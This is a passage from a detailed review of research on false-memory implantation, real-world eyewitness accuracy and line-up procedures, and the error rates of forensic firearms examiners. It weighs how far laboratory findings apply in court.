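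Getting lost in a shop is an awkward choice of false event because it happens to many children. Murphy and colleagues had to exclude another 63 people, a third of everyone who began the study, because their relatives thought they might have been lost in this way or weren't confident that they hadn't been. Relatives also forget, so some of the remaining 123 had probably been lost too. Neither experiment had a comparison group who were asked about getting lost without being told that a relative remembered it, so neither shows how many people would report such a memory without any suggestion.

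### One set of interviews, six rates

The false-memory rate in the Irish data ranges from 4% to 66%, depending on the scoring rule. The lowest figure comes from *Lost in the Mall?* (2024), in which Andrews and Brewin rescored the transcripts.

| Who counts as having a false memory | People | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Coders found a full memory | 10 of 123 | 8% |
| Coders found a full or partial memory | 43 of 123 | 35% |
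| The same, leaving out three people whose memory may have been real | 40 of 120 | 33% |
| The participant said they remembered the event | 17 of 123 | 14% |
| The participant said they remembered it or believed it had happened | 81 of 123 | 66% |
| The strictest rescoring | 5 of 123 | 4% |

Most of the 35% consists of partial memories. Under the Irish rules, any element of memory counted, "however minor", but speculation alone did not. One participant wrote that she only vaguely remembered how nice the elderly lady was and the relief of being back with her mother, which counted as a partial memory. The coders often disagreed about such cases, with agreement of 0.60 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

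The number of false memories also depends on whether coders or participants judge them. Just before revealing the deception, the interviewers asked participants whether they remembered each event, and only 17 said they remembered being lost. Murphy and colleagues' published agreement figures imply that all 17 were among the 43 whom the coders had counted. The figures also imply that, of the other 26, 19 believed the event had happened but did not remember it, and seven neither remembered nor believed it, so it is hard to see how those seven had a false memory.

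Another 64 people believed the story without remembering it. It is reasonable to believe what your mother apparently says about your childhood, and doing so doesn't require a faulty memory. But beliefs can have serious consequences. Murphy and colleagues cite research in which people who came to believe they had once had a bad experience with a food changed what they intended to eat, whether or not they remembered it. Someone who merely believes that a parent abused them might break off contact or go to the police. In court, though, a witness who says "I don't remember it, but I believe it happened" is not giving evidence from memory.

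Greene and colleagues report that 17% of participants in the follow-up survey said they had definitely or probably exaggerated or gone along with the interviewer.

Murphy and colleagues also asked whether outsiders would find the memories convincing. They gave 1,006 mock jurors extracts from the interviews of 111 participants. The mock jurors thought the participant was describing a memory in 39% of cases. For the same 111 participants, the coders thought so in 32% of cases, and the participants themselves in 12%.

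The details make this less worrying. When the speaker claimed to remember being lost, 70% of mock jurors believed the event had really happened. When the speaker neither remembered nor believed it, 58% still thought it had. The mock jurors seem to have accepted most of what they read, which is unsurprising because nobody had warned them that any of it might be false. They also read extracts about true events, but the published comparison covers only the false event, so it does not show whether they could tell true events from the false one.

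### Rescoring the transcripts

Andrews and Brewin re-examined the transcripts of the 43 people for six details of the false story: the participant's age, being lost for an extended time, crying, the suggested shop, the elderly woman and the reunion with the family. On average, participants explicitly recalled 1.47 of the six. *Current state of 'lost in the mall'* (Drouin, Ross and Cornelius, 2025), a review written for expert witnesses, reports that people whom the original coders had credited with a full memory recalled 2.70 details on average, those with a partial memory recalled 1.09, and nobody recalled more than four.

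Two of the ten people with full memories and 19 of the 33 with partial memories did not explicitly recall being lost, a central detail. *New research interrogates implanting and judgements of false memory* (2025), a press release from Andrews's university, Royal Holloway, adds that 30% of these 43 people recalled none of the six details.

About half of the 43 also described something that may have happened to them, such as getting lost in a different shop or being left behind somewhere. In their Scientific American article about the work, *People Likely Aren't as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought*, Andrews and Brewin stress that these people clearly distinguished the real event from the suggested one. One participant did not really remember the occasion in the story but said that "me getting lost in the shop was a regular occurrence".

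Andrews and Brewin then removed people with potentially true experiences, required a minimum of core details and took the participants' own reports into account. This reduced the count from 43 people to five, or 4% of the sample. That percentage is slightly too low even by their own reasoning. If people with potentially true experiences should be excluded, they should be excluded from the total as well as the count. About 31% of the sample described such experiences, so about 85 people would remain, and five of 85 is 6%.

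Other objections are stronger. Murphy and Greene (2025), in *Who Got Lost in the Mall?*, argue that the six details were poorly chosen and that a simple count gives the name of the shop as much weight as the fact of being lost. Drouin and colleagues report that none of the people with full memories mentioned being five years old, so in practice they could score at most five of the six details. People describing a childhood memory rarely say how old they were unless asked. The new coding was also not very reliable, with agreement as low as 0.49 for some details.

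Wade, Riesthuis and colleagues, including Loftus, make a more fundamental objection in *Still Lost in the Mall* (2025). They argue that people reconstruct memories instead of replaying them, so we should expect a false memory to contain pieces of real experience, general knowledge and guesswork. Someone who was once lost on a beach might draw on that fear when forming a false memory of being lost in a shop. On this view, Andrews and Brewin excluded real cases of false memory because the memories contained true material.

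This is a good argument against treating every trace of a real experience as disqualifying. It is weaker for participants who described a real occasion and said it was not the one in the story, because they had kept the two apart. It also doesn't apply to the people who never recalled being lost. Loftus and Pickrell wrote that people can be "led to remember entire events that never actually happened to them", but few of the 43 came close to that.

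For a court, the most useful of these figures is probably the 14% who said they remembered the event, since a witness has to claim at least that. But it may overstate the effect of suggestion, because some of these 17 people may have been remembering a real event. Eight of them had already described a memory in the booklet, before any interview. The other nine, about 7% of the sample, came to remember the event over the following weeks. People who said they remembered being lost were also less willing to testify to it than to the true events. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated their willingness at 5.3 on average, compared with 7.2 for the true events.

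### Stronger pressure and stranger events

In 2017 the psychologist Alan Scoboria and colleagues published a *mega-analysis*, which pools the original records of several studies instead of their published averages. They used a single set of rules to rescore transcripts from eight implantation studies with 423 participants in total. French, in *Replicating a classic false memory study*, reports that they found false memories in 30.4% of participants. Murphy and colleagues break this down into 11% "robust", 11% "full" and 9% "partial", and report that another 23% accepted the suggestion to some degree without remembering the event.

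Other papers report even this careful figure differently. Drouin and colleagues give the average as 22%, which matches the breakdown if partial memories are left out. Greene and colleagues put it at nearly half, which doesn't match any obvious sum of the categories. An expert who quotes a rate from the mega-analysis should therefore say what was counted. The single scoring system makes the eight studies comparable, but it still relies on researchers' judgments of what participants said, so the objection that participants might disagree with those judgments remains.

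The rate also depends on how hard the interviewers push, so there is no natural rate of false memory for researchers to discover in these experiments. In a 2021 study by Aileen Oeberst and colleagues, which Greene and colleagues describe, some participants heard only that their parents had reported the events. Others also received guided imagery, praise for any details they produced and encouragement to try harder. By the third interview, 27% of the first group had a false memory, compared with 56% of the second.

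Several teams have used events that are rarer or more upsetting than getting lost. In a 1995 study by Ira Hyman and colleagues, 51 students each heard one of three false stories, including one about spilling a punch bowl on the bride's parents at a wedding. Nobody remembered the false event at the first interview, but about 25% did by the third. In 1999, Stephen Porter, John Yuille and Darrin Lehman gave 77 students false accounts of frightening events, such as a serious animal attack. They found that 26% formed a complete false memory and another 30% formed a partial one. Yuille had earlier criticized psychologists for studying "laboratory witnesses", but he evidently saw some use for the laboratory in studying this problem.

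The highest well-known rate of implanted false memories also fell the most when rescored. In 2015, Shaw and Porter reported that 70% of participants who were falsely told they had committed a crime in their early teens came to remember committing it. In 2018, Wade and two colleagues rescored the interviews using two established systems that separate remembering an event from merely accepting that it happened, and obtained rates of 26% and 30%.

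These studies show that a false event need not be as ordinary as getting lost. They don't show that plausibility is irrelevant. Kathy Pezdek and Danelle Hodge tested this directly in 1999 with children aged five to seven and nine to twelve. They suggested that each child had once been lost in a mall and had once been given a rectal enema. Most of the children remembered neither event. Those who did remember one were far more likely to remember being lost, according to Szojka, Block and La Rooy (2025), in *Is It Time to Leave the Shopping Mall Behind?*

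Pezdek and Hodge chose the enema as an implausible event, and Szojka and colleagues use the result to argue that false memories of abuse should also be hard to implant. This is the closest evidence available, since no ethics board would let researchers try to implant a memory of sexual abuse. But an enema is more embarrassing to talk about than getting lost, so some of the difference may reflect what children were willing to report.

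### From shopping malls to abuse allegations

Wade and colleagues think that rates of false memory may be lower in the laboratory than in real cases. Murphy and Greene agree, and call the laboratory procedure "light-touch". The Irish participants discussed the false event in two interviews of 20 to 30 minutes that also covered three other events. In a real case, a therapist or relative may return to a suspicion for months.

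Szojka and colleagues argue that the laboratory rate is too high to apply to child sexual abuse. The experimenters supply a complete story, attribute it to a trusted relative and place it among true events. The participant has no reason to suspect a trick and nothing to lose by agreeing. Being lost is also easy to imagine because it happens in so many books and television programmes, whereas most children who have not been abused have no such script for abuse. Szojka and colleagues conclude that these experiments have too little external validity to inform investigations of such allegations.

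Their points about the procedure and plausibility are strong, but other parts of their argument concern different problems. They cite an estimate that half of substantiated victims at first deny the abuse when questioned. This is a good reason to think that many true cases go unreported, but it is little evidence of whether a person who was never abused could come to remember abuse under suggestion. They also cite a study of 500 reported cases in the United States, of which 53% led to an investigation and 17% reached court. These figures show that the system drops most cases, but they don't show that it drops the false ones.

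Much of their evidence also concerns children, while the "lost in the mall" experiment came out of a dispute about adults in therapy. An adult may find abuse more plausible than a child does, particularly if a therapist has said that her symptoms are typical of it. In a model that Giuliana Mazzoni, Loftus and Irving Kirsch proposed in 2001, a person must first find an event plausible, then believe that it probably happened, and then mistake images of it for memories. A therapist who makes abuse seem more plausible would be helping with the first step. This is a reason to expect false memories of abuse in some therapy cases, but it doesn't show how many.

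As with weapon focus, some differences between experiments and real cases would raise the rate of false memories in real cases and others would lower it, so neither side can justify treating the laboratory rate as a minimum or a maximum.

### From a rate to a particular allegation

The experiments support the claim that suggestion can produce a false memory. Five people still count as having false memories under the strictest rescoring, and other researchers have found similar results with events much less common than getting lost. If a lawyer says that nobody could sincerely remember something that never happened, an expert can cite these studies in reply.

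Wade and colleagues consider the exact rate of implantation less important than the fact that it can happen, and Drouin and colleagues call this possibility "the central issue". That is right if the dispute is about what is possible, but it doesn't much help a juror who wants to know how likely a false memory is.

The laboratory rate is the share of people who form a false memory after a suggestion, so even an agreed rate would not give the juror the share of reported memories that are false. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people go through the same suggestive therapy, and that 80% of those who were abused report it.

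| Really abused | True reports | False-memory rate among the others | False reports | Share of all reports that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 4% | 36 | 31% |
| 100 | 80 | 35% | 315 | 80% |
| 500 | 400 | 4% | 20 | 5% |
| 500 | 400 | 35% | 175 | 30% |

A 4% rate and a 35% rate can therefore lead to nearly the same share of false reports, depending on how many of the people in therapy were abused. Nobody knows that base rate for actual therapy clients. None of these rows applies to someone who made an allegation that nobody had suggested to them.

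An expert can still help the court by examining how the memory came about. The experiments give reasons to look for repeated questioning, instructions to imagine the event, a trusted person who vouches for it, and a memory that grew from one conversation to the next. Notes or recordings of therapy sessions may show whether these were present, but they wouldn't prove that the memory is false, since a therapist can use suggestive methods on someone who really was abused. The content of the memory doesn't prove whether it is true or false either. In the Irish study, false memories were on average less clear than true ones and were described in fewer words, but Drouin and colleagues agree with an earlier psychologist that there is "no clear way of discriminating" between authentic and fabricated memories.

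## Studies of real witnesses and real police line-ups

In studies of real crimes, the witnesses saw real violence, and their answers could send someone to prison. But the researchers usually can't be certain whether the suspect was the culprit, whereas experimenters know what happened because they arranged it. Researchers studying real crimes also can't control the lighting, the delay or the police's choice of witnesses, so when two groups of witnesses differ, they can't be sure why.

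Studies of real witnesses need a substitute for ground truth to judge accuracy. Researchers have used security recordings, witnesses' picks of fillers who are known to be innocent, the strength of the other evidence against a suspect, and DNA tests that cleared people after conviction. Each of these substitutes misses a different set of mistakes.

### Witnesses checked against the scene of the crime

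Yuille and Cutshall published the first formal study of this kind in 1986. A thief had taken guns and money from a gun shop, and he and the owner exchanged shots in the street outside. Four to five months later, the researchers interviewed thirteen witnesses who had given statements to the police. Cutshall and Yuille report that the witnesses were about as accurate in this interview as in their police statements, and gave 60% more information. According to Odinot, Wolters and van Koppen (2008), in *Eyewitness memory of a supermarket robbery*, 84.5% of the details from central witnesses to the gun shop robbery and 79.3% of those from peripheral witnesses were right.

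No camera recorded the shooting, so Yuille and Cutshall had to piece together what happened from the police evidence and the witnesses' accounts. If several witnesses made the same mistake, the researchers could have scored it as correct.

Woolnough and MacLeod (2001), in *Watching the birdie watching you*, avoided this problem by comparing police statements with closed-circuit recordings of eight assaults. Victims and bystanders were right about 96% of the details that the recordings could verify. Most of those details were actions, such as who hit whom. A recording may not settle what someone said or their eye colour, so the 96% covers details that a camera shows well, and witnesses may also see those details well.

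In February 2007, two armed men robbed a supermarket in the Dutch town of Gorinchem just after closing time. The robbery took less than three minutes, and nine security cameras recorded it. Three months later, Odinot and her colleagues interviewed 14 of the 28 employees who had been there and broke their accounts into 1,485 details that they could check against the recordings.

The employees were right about 84% of these details. They were more accurate when they told the story in their own words (90%) than when they answered follow-up questions (78%), even though the interviewers asked open questions and introduced no new information. Individual accuracy ranged from 75% to 97%. A television programme had shown a reconstruction of the robbery with some details wrong, but the 11 employees who watched it showed no sign of having absorbed the errors.

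Odinot and colleagues also found that employees who reported a strong emotional impact were more accurate (88%) than those who reported a weaker one (81%). This seems to contradict the laboratory finding that high stress impairs memory. Flowe and colleagues point out that the gun-shop witnesses who reported more stress had also been closer to the thief, so a better view may have made up for any harm stress did to their memory. Closeness is a less likely explanation in the supermarket, where central and peripheral witnesses reported similar emotional impact. But the difference there is weak evidence about stress, because only 14 people rated their feelings, and they did so three months afterwards.

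These three studies give a more favourable picture of witnesses than many experiments do, but they score only what witnesses chose to report, which favours cautious people. More importantly, they test memory for events, whereas most disputed eyewitness evidence concerns a face. The supermarket robbers, for example, wore balaclavas, so witnesses could not be tested on their faces. An expert therefore cannot use the 84% accuracy figure to tell a jury how often real witnesses pick the right man from six photographs.

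### Fillers and other evidence

Real line-ups provide some ground truth, because the police know that the fillers are innocent. *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* (Wixted and Mickes, 2025) gives the counts for 348 line-ups that the Houston Police Department ran with real witnesses. The witnesses picked the suspect in 114, a filler in 104 and nobody in 130. Nearly half of the witnesses who picked someone therefore picked a person known to be innocent.

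If the witnesses had been guessing, about one pick in six would have fallen on the suspect. More than half did, so that figure does not mean that half of the suspect identifications were wrong. Witnesses made many mistakes by picking fillers, but the police discard those picks. The dangerous mistakes are among the 114 picks of suspects, and nobody can directly tell which ones they are.

Another approach is to judge whether an identification was correct by the strength of the other evidence. In *Predicting accuracy in eyewitness showups*, Mickes, Amendola and colleagues (2026) used a scale to rate this evidence for 153 show-ups in two American jurisdictions. If a suspect had the stolen phone in his pocket, for example, the witness who identified him was probably right. This method is reasonable when detectives collect the other evidence independently of the identification. It is less reliable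 if they search harder for evidence against someone a witness has already identified, because a mistaken identification could then lead to evidence that appears to confirm it.

### Why exonerations cannot give an error rate

DNA tests can show with near certainty that a witness identified the wrong person. The National Academies report that such tests have cleared more than 375 convicted people in the United States, and that mistaken identifications contributed to about 70% of those convictions. That figure covers only wrongful convictions, so it does not measure how often witnesses are mistaken in general.

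Calculating a real error rate would require the total number of identifications, which nobody knows. By one estimate, the police may use them in tens of thousands of cases a year. Dividing about 260 known mistakes by several decades of such cases would give a tiny error rate, but this would be equally misleading, because most mistakes never come to light. The exonerations come mainly from sexual assaults because investigators seldom have DNA to test in a robbery. The exonerations also leave out people who were acquitted or never charged.

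Exonerations also can't show what causes mistakes unless researchers compare them with correct identifications. In 2005, Samuel Gross and colleagues examined 69 cases in which DNA had cleared black men convicted of raping strangers. About half of the victims were white, whereas victim surveys suggested that only 5% or 6% should have been. Gross and colleagues inferred that own-race bias had led witnesses to identify the wrong men.

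Flowe and colleagues reply that victim surveys are the wrong comparison, because many women never report a rape, and both reporting and conviction may depend on the races of the people involved. In the San Diego police files, 47% of the rapes by strangers that police had referred for prosecution were cross-race. Similarly, the National Research Council, citing the Innocence Project, reports that the mistake was cross-racial in 42% of cases with a mistaken identification.

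These figures show that a factor can be common among mistakes simply because it is common among all the cases that reach that stage. But they come from different places and different mixes of crimes, and the San Diego figure includes every combination of races, so they don't show that the own-race bias is harmless, and Flowe and colleagues don't claim that it is.

### Weapons in police files

Archival researchers work from police records, which usually cover far more cases than anyone could study by interviewing witnesses. Flowe and colleagues cite three such studies that compared crimes with and without a weapon, and none found a significant difference in how often witnesses identified the suspect. Another archival study, by Graham Wagstaff and colleagues in 2003, found that the presence of a weapon had no significant effect on descriptions of offenders. Results for the own-race bias were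 mixed.

These studies mostly measured how often witnesses picked the suspect, which is not the same as accuracy, so they do not establish that weapon focus disappears in real crimes. In an invented example, half of all suspects are guilty. Witnesses pick 60% of guilty suspects and 10% of innocent ones when there was no weapon, and 50% and 20% when there was one. They pick the suspect in 35% of line-ups either way, so the police files show no difference, but the share of those picks that are right is 86% without a weapon and 71% with one.

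Many witnesses never view a line-up, and if they are the ones who stared at the gun and barely saw the robber's face, leaving them out may also hide a weapon effect. The National Research Council notes that the files often lack basic information, such as how long the witness saw the culprit. The archival results can't show that the laboratory effect is absent from real cases, but they are a good reason not to tell a jury that it is bound to appear.

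### What a confident identification is worth

Psychologists no longer think that a witness's confidence has little to do with accuracy, a change that Mickes and colleagues attribute to newer methods. Many early studies reduced the relationship to a single correlation, which was often low. Researchers now group the witnesses who picked a suspect by how confident they were, and calculate what share of each group was right.

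In 2017, John Wixted and Gary Wells used this approach to review the laboratory research. They concluded that a witness's confidence is a good guide to accuracy when the police run a "pristine" line-up, and that identifications made with high confidence are often more than 95% correct. A pristine line-up has one suspect and at least five fillers who resemble him. The officer running it doesn't know which person is the suspect, and the witness is told that the culprit may not be there. It must also be the first test of the witness's memory of that suspect. The conclusion applies to the confidence the witness expresses during that first test, not at trial.

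In a 2016 paper, Wixted and other colleagues had already looked for the same pattern in Houston. Witnesses there rated their identifications as "positive", "strong tentative" or "weak tentative", which correspond to high, medium and low confidence.

| Confidence | Picked the suspect | Picked a filler | Share of picks that fell on the suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 71 | 17 | 81% |
| Medium | 28 | 33 | 46% |
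| Low | 15 | 54 | 22% |

The witnesses with low confidence did little better than guessing, which would put 17% of picks on the suspect. We can roughly estimate accuracy from these counts. In a fair line-up, witnesses are no more likely to pick an innocent suspect than any one of the five fillers, so in line-ups without the culprit they should pick about one innocent suspect for every five fillers. Even if all 17 of the filler picks by high-confidence witnesses came from such line-ups, we would expect only three or four innocent people among the 71 suspects they picked, and about 95% of their identifications would be right. The same calculation gives 76% for medium confidence and 28% for low.

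Wixted and his colleagues used a more complete version of this reasoning, called a signal detection model. It assumes that every face in the line-up produces a memory signal, and that the witness considers only the face with the strongest signal and picks it if the signal passes a threshold. A stronger signal also makes the witness more confident. The model assumes that guilty suspects produce stronger signals on average than fillers do, and that innocent suspects produce the same signals as fillers. The researchers then looked for the thresholds, memory strength and proportion of guilty suspects that best reproduced the police counts.

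On this model, only 35% of the Houston suspects were guilty. Wixted and Mickes themselves call it counterintuitive that anyone can estimate this from data in which nobody knows who is guilty. Roughly, the reasoning is that witnesses confidently picked so many suspects that their memories of the culprits must have been strong. If memories were that strong and most suspects were guilty, witnesses would have picked fewer fillers and rejected fewer line-ups than they did.

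### How the share of guilty suspects changes the answer

The estimate of 35% matters because the share of correct identifications depends on how many suspects are guilty, as it does in experiments. In an invented example, witnesses pick guilty suspects 50% of the time and innocent ones 5% of the time. If *p* is the share of suspects who are guilty, then the probability that a picked suspect is guilty is:

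P(guilty | picked) = 0.50*p* / (0.50*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*))

When half of 1,000 suspects are guilty, witnesses pick 250 guilty people and 25 innocent ones, so 91% of the picks are right. When only a fifth are guilty, they pick 100 guilty people and 40 innocent ones, and 71% are right. Detectives therefore affect the reliability of an identification before the witness sees any photographs. If they put people in line-ups on little more than a hunch, a larger share of the identifications will be wrong.

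A recent experiment shows that confidence makes a large difference here. Ayala and colleagues tested 6,230 people online, with simulated viewing distances from 10 to 210 feet, to study the words witnesses use to justify their choices. The experiment resembled the Houston study closely enough for Wixted and Mickes to compare the two. The percentages below show how many suspect identifications would be correct, calculated from the published counts for line-ups that showed all the photographs together.

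| Confidence | Half of suspects guilty | 35% guilty | 20% guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 98% | 96% | 92% |
| Medium | 92% | 85% | 73% |
| Low | 80% | 68% | 50% |

A highly confident identification remains strong evidence even when most suspects are innocent, but a hesitant one may be no more reliable than a coin toss. Wixted and Mickes treat the agreement between the high-confidence figures and the Houston estimate as support for both studies.

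However, the two studies are less independent than they look, because they share an assumption. The experiment had no designated innocent suspect, so Wixted and Mickes used the standard method of counting one sixth of the wrong picks from culprit-absent line-ups as picks of an innocent suspect. This method, like the Houston estimate, assumes that the innocent suspect doesn't stand out. The experiment can't test whether real police line-ups meet that condition.

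### Can a court recognise a pristine line-up?

Critics of this research doubt that anyone can tell whether the conditions in an actual case were pristine, and the accuracy estimates depend on those conditions. Suppose that innocent suspects in Houston stood out enough that witnesses were three times as likely to pick them as any one filler. The rough calculation would then allow for about ten innocent people among the 71 high-confidence identifications, and accuracy could be as low as 86%. Wixted and Mickes report new analyses suggesting that unfair line-ups did not distort the Houston estimates. Even so, a judge has to assess one particular line-up, perhaps run by a less careful department than Houston's.

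The National Academies describe how Uriah Courtney was wrongly convicted after a flawed photo line-up. A 16-year-old girl escaped from a man who had dragged her into roadside bushes, and a passing driver saw the man's face. Both described a man with a goatee. The police then showed them photographs of Courtney and five fillers, only two of whom had any facial hair. The officer running the procedure knew which photograph was Courtney's. The girl said his photograph was "most similar" but that she was not sure, and put her confidence at 60%. By the trial, both witnesses were certain. Courtney spent eight years in prison before DNA tests cleared him.

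Wixted and Wells could fairly say that this case supports them, because the girl's first answer was a warning and the jury should have given it more weight than her later certainty. But somebody had recorded that answer. Without such a record, a court may have only the confidence the witness expresses at trial. Witnesses may also search social media for the culprit before the police contact them. The line-up is then not the first test of their memory, and the police may never learn of the earlier one.

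The supermarket study shows how witnesses can become more confident without any influence from the police. Employees who often thought back to the robbery were no more accurate than the others but more confident, including about details they got wrong. Even at the highest level of confidence, 16% of the answers to follow-up questions were incorrect. Odinot and colleagues conclude that courts should never accept confidence as evidence of accuracy. The study doesn't really contradict Wixted and Wells, since it concerns details recalled after three months of conversation, while their claim is about the first attempt to recognise a face.

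Several recent papers suggest that even high-confidence identifications may be much less accurate when the witness had a poor view of the culprit. But according to Wixted and Mickes, in both the laboratory and the Houston data, far fewer witnesses are highly confident after a poor view, and those few are still usually right. Wixted and Mickes leave open whether this holds in extreme conditions.

Response time may also help in judging whether an identification is accurate. In 2019, Travis Seale-Carlisle and colleagues examined response time alongside confidence in the laboratory and in police line-ups. Witnesses who identify a suspect quickly tend to be more accurate than those who take longer, but a court can use this only if someone timed the witness.

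Confidence also seems to be less informative in show-ups. Mickes and colleagues studied real show-ups and found that more confident witnesses were again more likely to be accurate, judging by the other evidence. But in earlier live experiments they describe, only 75% to 90% of high-confidence identifications were correct. An expert who quotes the 95% figure in a show-up case would be using a result from a different procedure.

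### Photographs together or one at a time

Police can show a witness photographs all at once (*simultaneously*) or one at a time (*sequentially*). Rod Lindsay and Gary Wells proposed the sequential method in 1985. They reasoned that a witness who sees all the faces together may pick whoever looks most like the culprit, even if the culprit isn't there.

Most of the experiments that followed seemed to prove them right. Researchers judged the two methods by the *diagnosticity ratio*, the rate at which witnesses pick guilty suspects divided by the rate at which they pick innocent ones. Sequential line-ups usually had the higher ratio. Witnesses picked somewhat fewer guilty suspects, but their picks of innocent suspects fell by a larger proportion. Many policy makers recommended the sequential method on this evidence, and police in many places adopted it.

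The National Research Council explained in its 2014 report that the ratio has a weakness because it combines how well witnesses can tell guilty from innocent suspects (*discriminability*) with how willing they are to pick anyone. If witnesses become more cautious, the ratio normally rises, even though their memories are no better. This can reverse a conclusion, as we can see from an example with invented figures.

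| Method and picks counted | Guilty suspects picked | Innocent suspects picked | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous, all picks | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| Sequential, all picks | 42% | 6% | 7 |
| Simultaneous, without the least confident picks | 45% | 6% | 7.5 |

In this example, the sequential method has only made witnesses more cautious. It looks better if we compare only the first two rows, but the police could get the same low rate of false identifications from simultaneous line-ups by disregarding hesitant witnesses, and they would catch more guilty people.

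Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) analysis makes this comparison at every level of confidence. Researchers plot the rate of correct identifications against the rate of false ones, starting with only the most confident picks and gradually adding the rest. The method with the higher curve has better discriminability. In 2012, Laura Mickes, Heather Flowe and John Wixted first compared the two formats this way and found an advantage for simultaneous line-ups. Wixted and Mickes report that some later experiments found no difference, but that every significant difference favoured the simultaneous method.

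The National Research Council was more cautious, calling the reported advantages small and noting that ROC analysis has its own problems. In particular, researchers use stated confidence to measure how willing a witness is to choose, although "very sure" may mean different things to different people. The council also said that if neither method improves discriminability, a society that particularly wants to avoid convicting the innocent could sensibly prefer the one that makes witnesses more cautious. But it could also try to get the same caution by changing the instructions.

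In many laboratory experiments, the sequential line-up ended as soon as the participant picked someone. Police normally show every photograph, so the results may not apply to their line-ups. National practices differ too. *US line-ups outperform UK line-ups* (Seale-Carlisle and Mickes, 2016) compared the American procedure of six photographs shown together with the British procedure of nine people shown in sequence on video. It found an advantage for the American procedure, but this can't be credited to simultaneous presentation alone because the procedures also differ in the number of people and the medium.

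Studies of real witnesses haven't settled the dispute either. Wells, Nancy Steblay and Jennifer Dysart ran a field experiment with witnesses in a few American jurisdictions, using filler picks in place of false identifications, and found a modest advantage for the sequential method. Karen Amendola and Wixted then re-analysed some of the cases, using other evidence as a guide to guilt, and their results favoured the simultaneous method. The experiment thus supported different methods depending on the substitute for ground truth and the cases included. *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* (2025), a review that compares eyewitness research with fingerprint research, cites a large field study that found minimal differences between the methods when the police followed other good practices. It adds that many American departments still use sequential line-ups.

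In Houston, witnesses picked the suspect in 36% of the simultaneous line-ups and 29% of the sequential ones. They picked a filler in 26% and 35%, respectively. The share who picked nobody was almost the same, at 38% and 37%, so there was no sign that the sequential method made these witnesses more cautious. The signal detection model estimated discriminability, the distance between the average memory signals of guilty and innocent suspects, at 2.93 standard deviations for simultaneous line-ups and 2.03 for sequential ones. In the experiment by Ayala and colleagues, the figures were 1.96 and 1.69.

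By these estimates, real witnesses were better than laboratory participants at telling guilty from innocent suspects. This counts against the argument that witnesses perform best in laboratories. Wixted and Mickes suggest that the police may give line-ups mainly to witnesses who had a good view, and they note that participants who watched from 10 or 60 feet did about as well as the Houston witnesses. If that is right, the difference comes from which witnesses are given line-ups, and it is not evidence that danger improves memory.

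The evidence no longer justifies telling police that sequential line-ups are more accurate, and it leans slightly towards simultaneous ones. This change came more from a different measure of accuracy than from field research. The early experiments found a real effect on the diagnosticity ratio, but many readers mistook the ratio for a measure of memory.

### Laboratory and field results across psychology

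Few eyewitness findings have had a clean test in the field, so comparisons of laboratory and field results elsewhere in psychology are useful. Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman compared the two across 38 topics in 1999 and found a correlation of about 0.7 between their effect sizes. Effects that were large in the laboratory were generally also large outside it.

Gregory Mitchell repeated the exercise in 2012 with 217 comparisons from 82 meta-analyses, and found that the correlation between laboratory and field results varied widely between disciplines. It was about 0.9 in industrial and organisational psychology, which studies people at work, but about 0.5 in social psychology. Social psychology also had the most effects that changed direction between the laboratory and the field. Large laboratory effects were more likely to hold up than small or medium ones.

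Even a high correlation doesn't mean the effects are the same size. If every field effect were half as large as its laboratory counterpart, the correlation would still be 1. Laboratory results are also easier to check in a workplace, where an employer can count sales or errors, than in a police station, so these comparisons may be a poor guide to eyewitness research.

Mitchell's finding about effect sizes is the most relevant to an expert on weapon focus, because a weapon has only a small effect on line-up identification even in the laboratory.

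## Error-rate studies of forensic examiners

Researchers who study forensic examiners can test the same professionals who testify, whereas eyewitness researchers have to generalize from members of the public to the witness in court. In a *black-box study*, researchers send examiners bullets, cartridge cases or fingerprints of known origin and score the answers for accuracy, without asking how the examiners reached them. *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior* (2019) reports, for example, that an FBI fingerprint study published in 2011 gave each of 169 examiners about 100 items from a pool of 744.

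Prosecutors cite the error rates from these studies as evidence that examiners are accurate in casework. Khan and Carriquiry (2022), in *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies*, note that American judges are explicitly told that the results apply to examiners across the whole discipline.

Most of the recent debate is about firearms. A gun's barrel scratches the bullet, and its firing pin and other parts mark the cartridge case, the metal shell left after the shot. An examiner uses a microscope to compare these marks with marks from test shots. The usual answers are *identification* (the same gun), *elimination* (different guns) and *inconclusive*.

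### One study, three error rates

Baldwin, Bajic and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of False-Positive and False-Negative Error Rates in Cartridge Case Comparisons*, sent 15 sets of cartridge cases to each of 284 volunteers and received answers from 218. Each set contained three cases from one gun and a fourth to compare with them. The fourth came from the same gun in five sets and from a different gun in ten. All the guns were new pistols of the same model, so examiners could not rule out a gun by its design.

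| Answer | Same gun | Different guns |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 1,075 | 22 |
| Inconclusive | 11 | 735 |
| Elimination | 4 | 1,421 |
| Total | 1,090 | 2,178 |

Baldwin and colleagues divided the 22 false identifications by all 2,178 different-gun comparisons to get a false-positive rate of 1.0%. By this method, an examiner who answered "inconclusive" every time would have an error rate of zero. Leaving out the inconclusives gives 22 errors in 1,443 answers, or 1.5%. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology evidently did this in 2016, since its report, quoted by Kaye, gives the rate as 1 in 66. Counting the inconclusives as errors gives 757 errors in 2,178 comparisons, or 35%.

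These percentages measure different things. The first is how often examiners declared a match when there was none. The second is how often they were wrong about different-gun pairs when they gave a definite answer. The third is how often they failed to rule out a gun that had not fired the cartridge. That failure matters a great deal to the gun's owner, but the percentage is not a rate of false matches.

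As with line-ups, the share of identifications that are wrong depends on the mix of cases. In this study, 22 of 1,097 identifications (2.0%) were wrong, but both items came from the same gun in a third of the comparisons. If that proportion had been a tenth, about 8% of identifications would have been wrong. Nobody knows what proportion of comparisons in casework involve items from the same gun.

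An average error rate does not describe the individual examiner who testifies. In the study by Baldwin and colleagues, five of the 218 participants made 20 of the 22 false identifications. Baldwin and colleagues warn that their result does not mean that each examiner makes a false identification 1% of the time. Because the study was anonymous, a court cannot find out whether its expert was one of the five.

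### When "inconclusive" is the right answer

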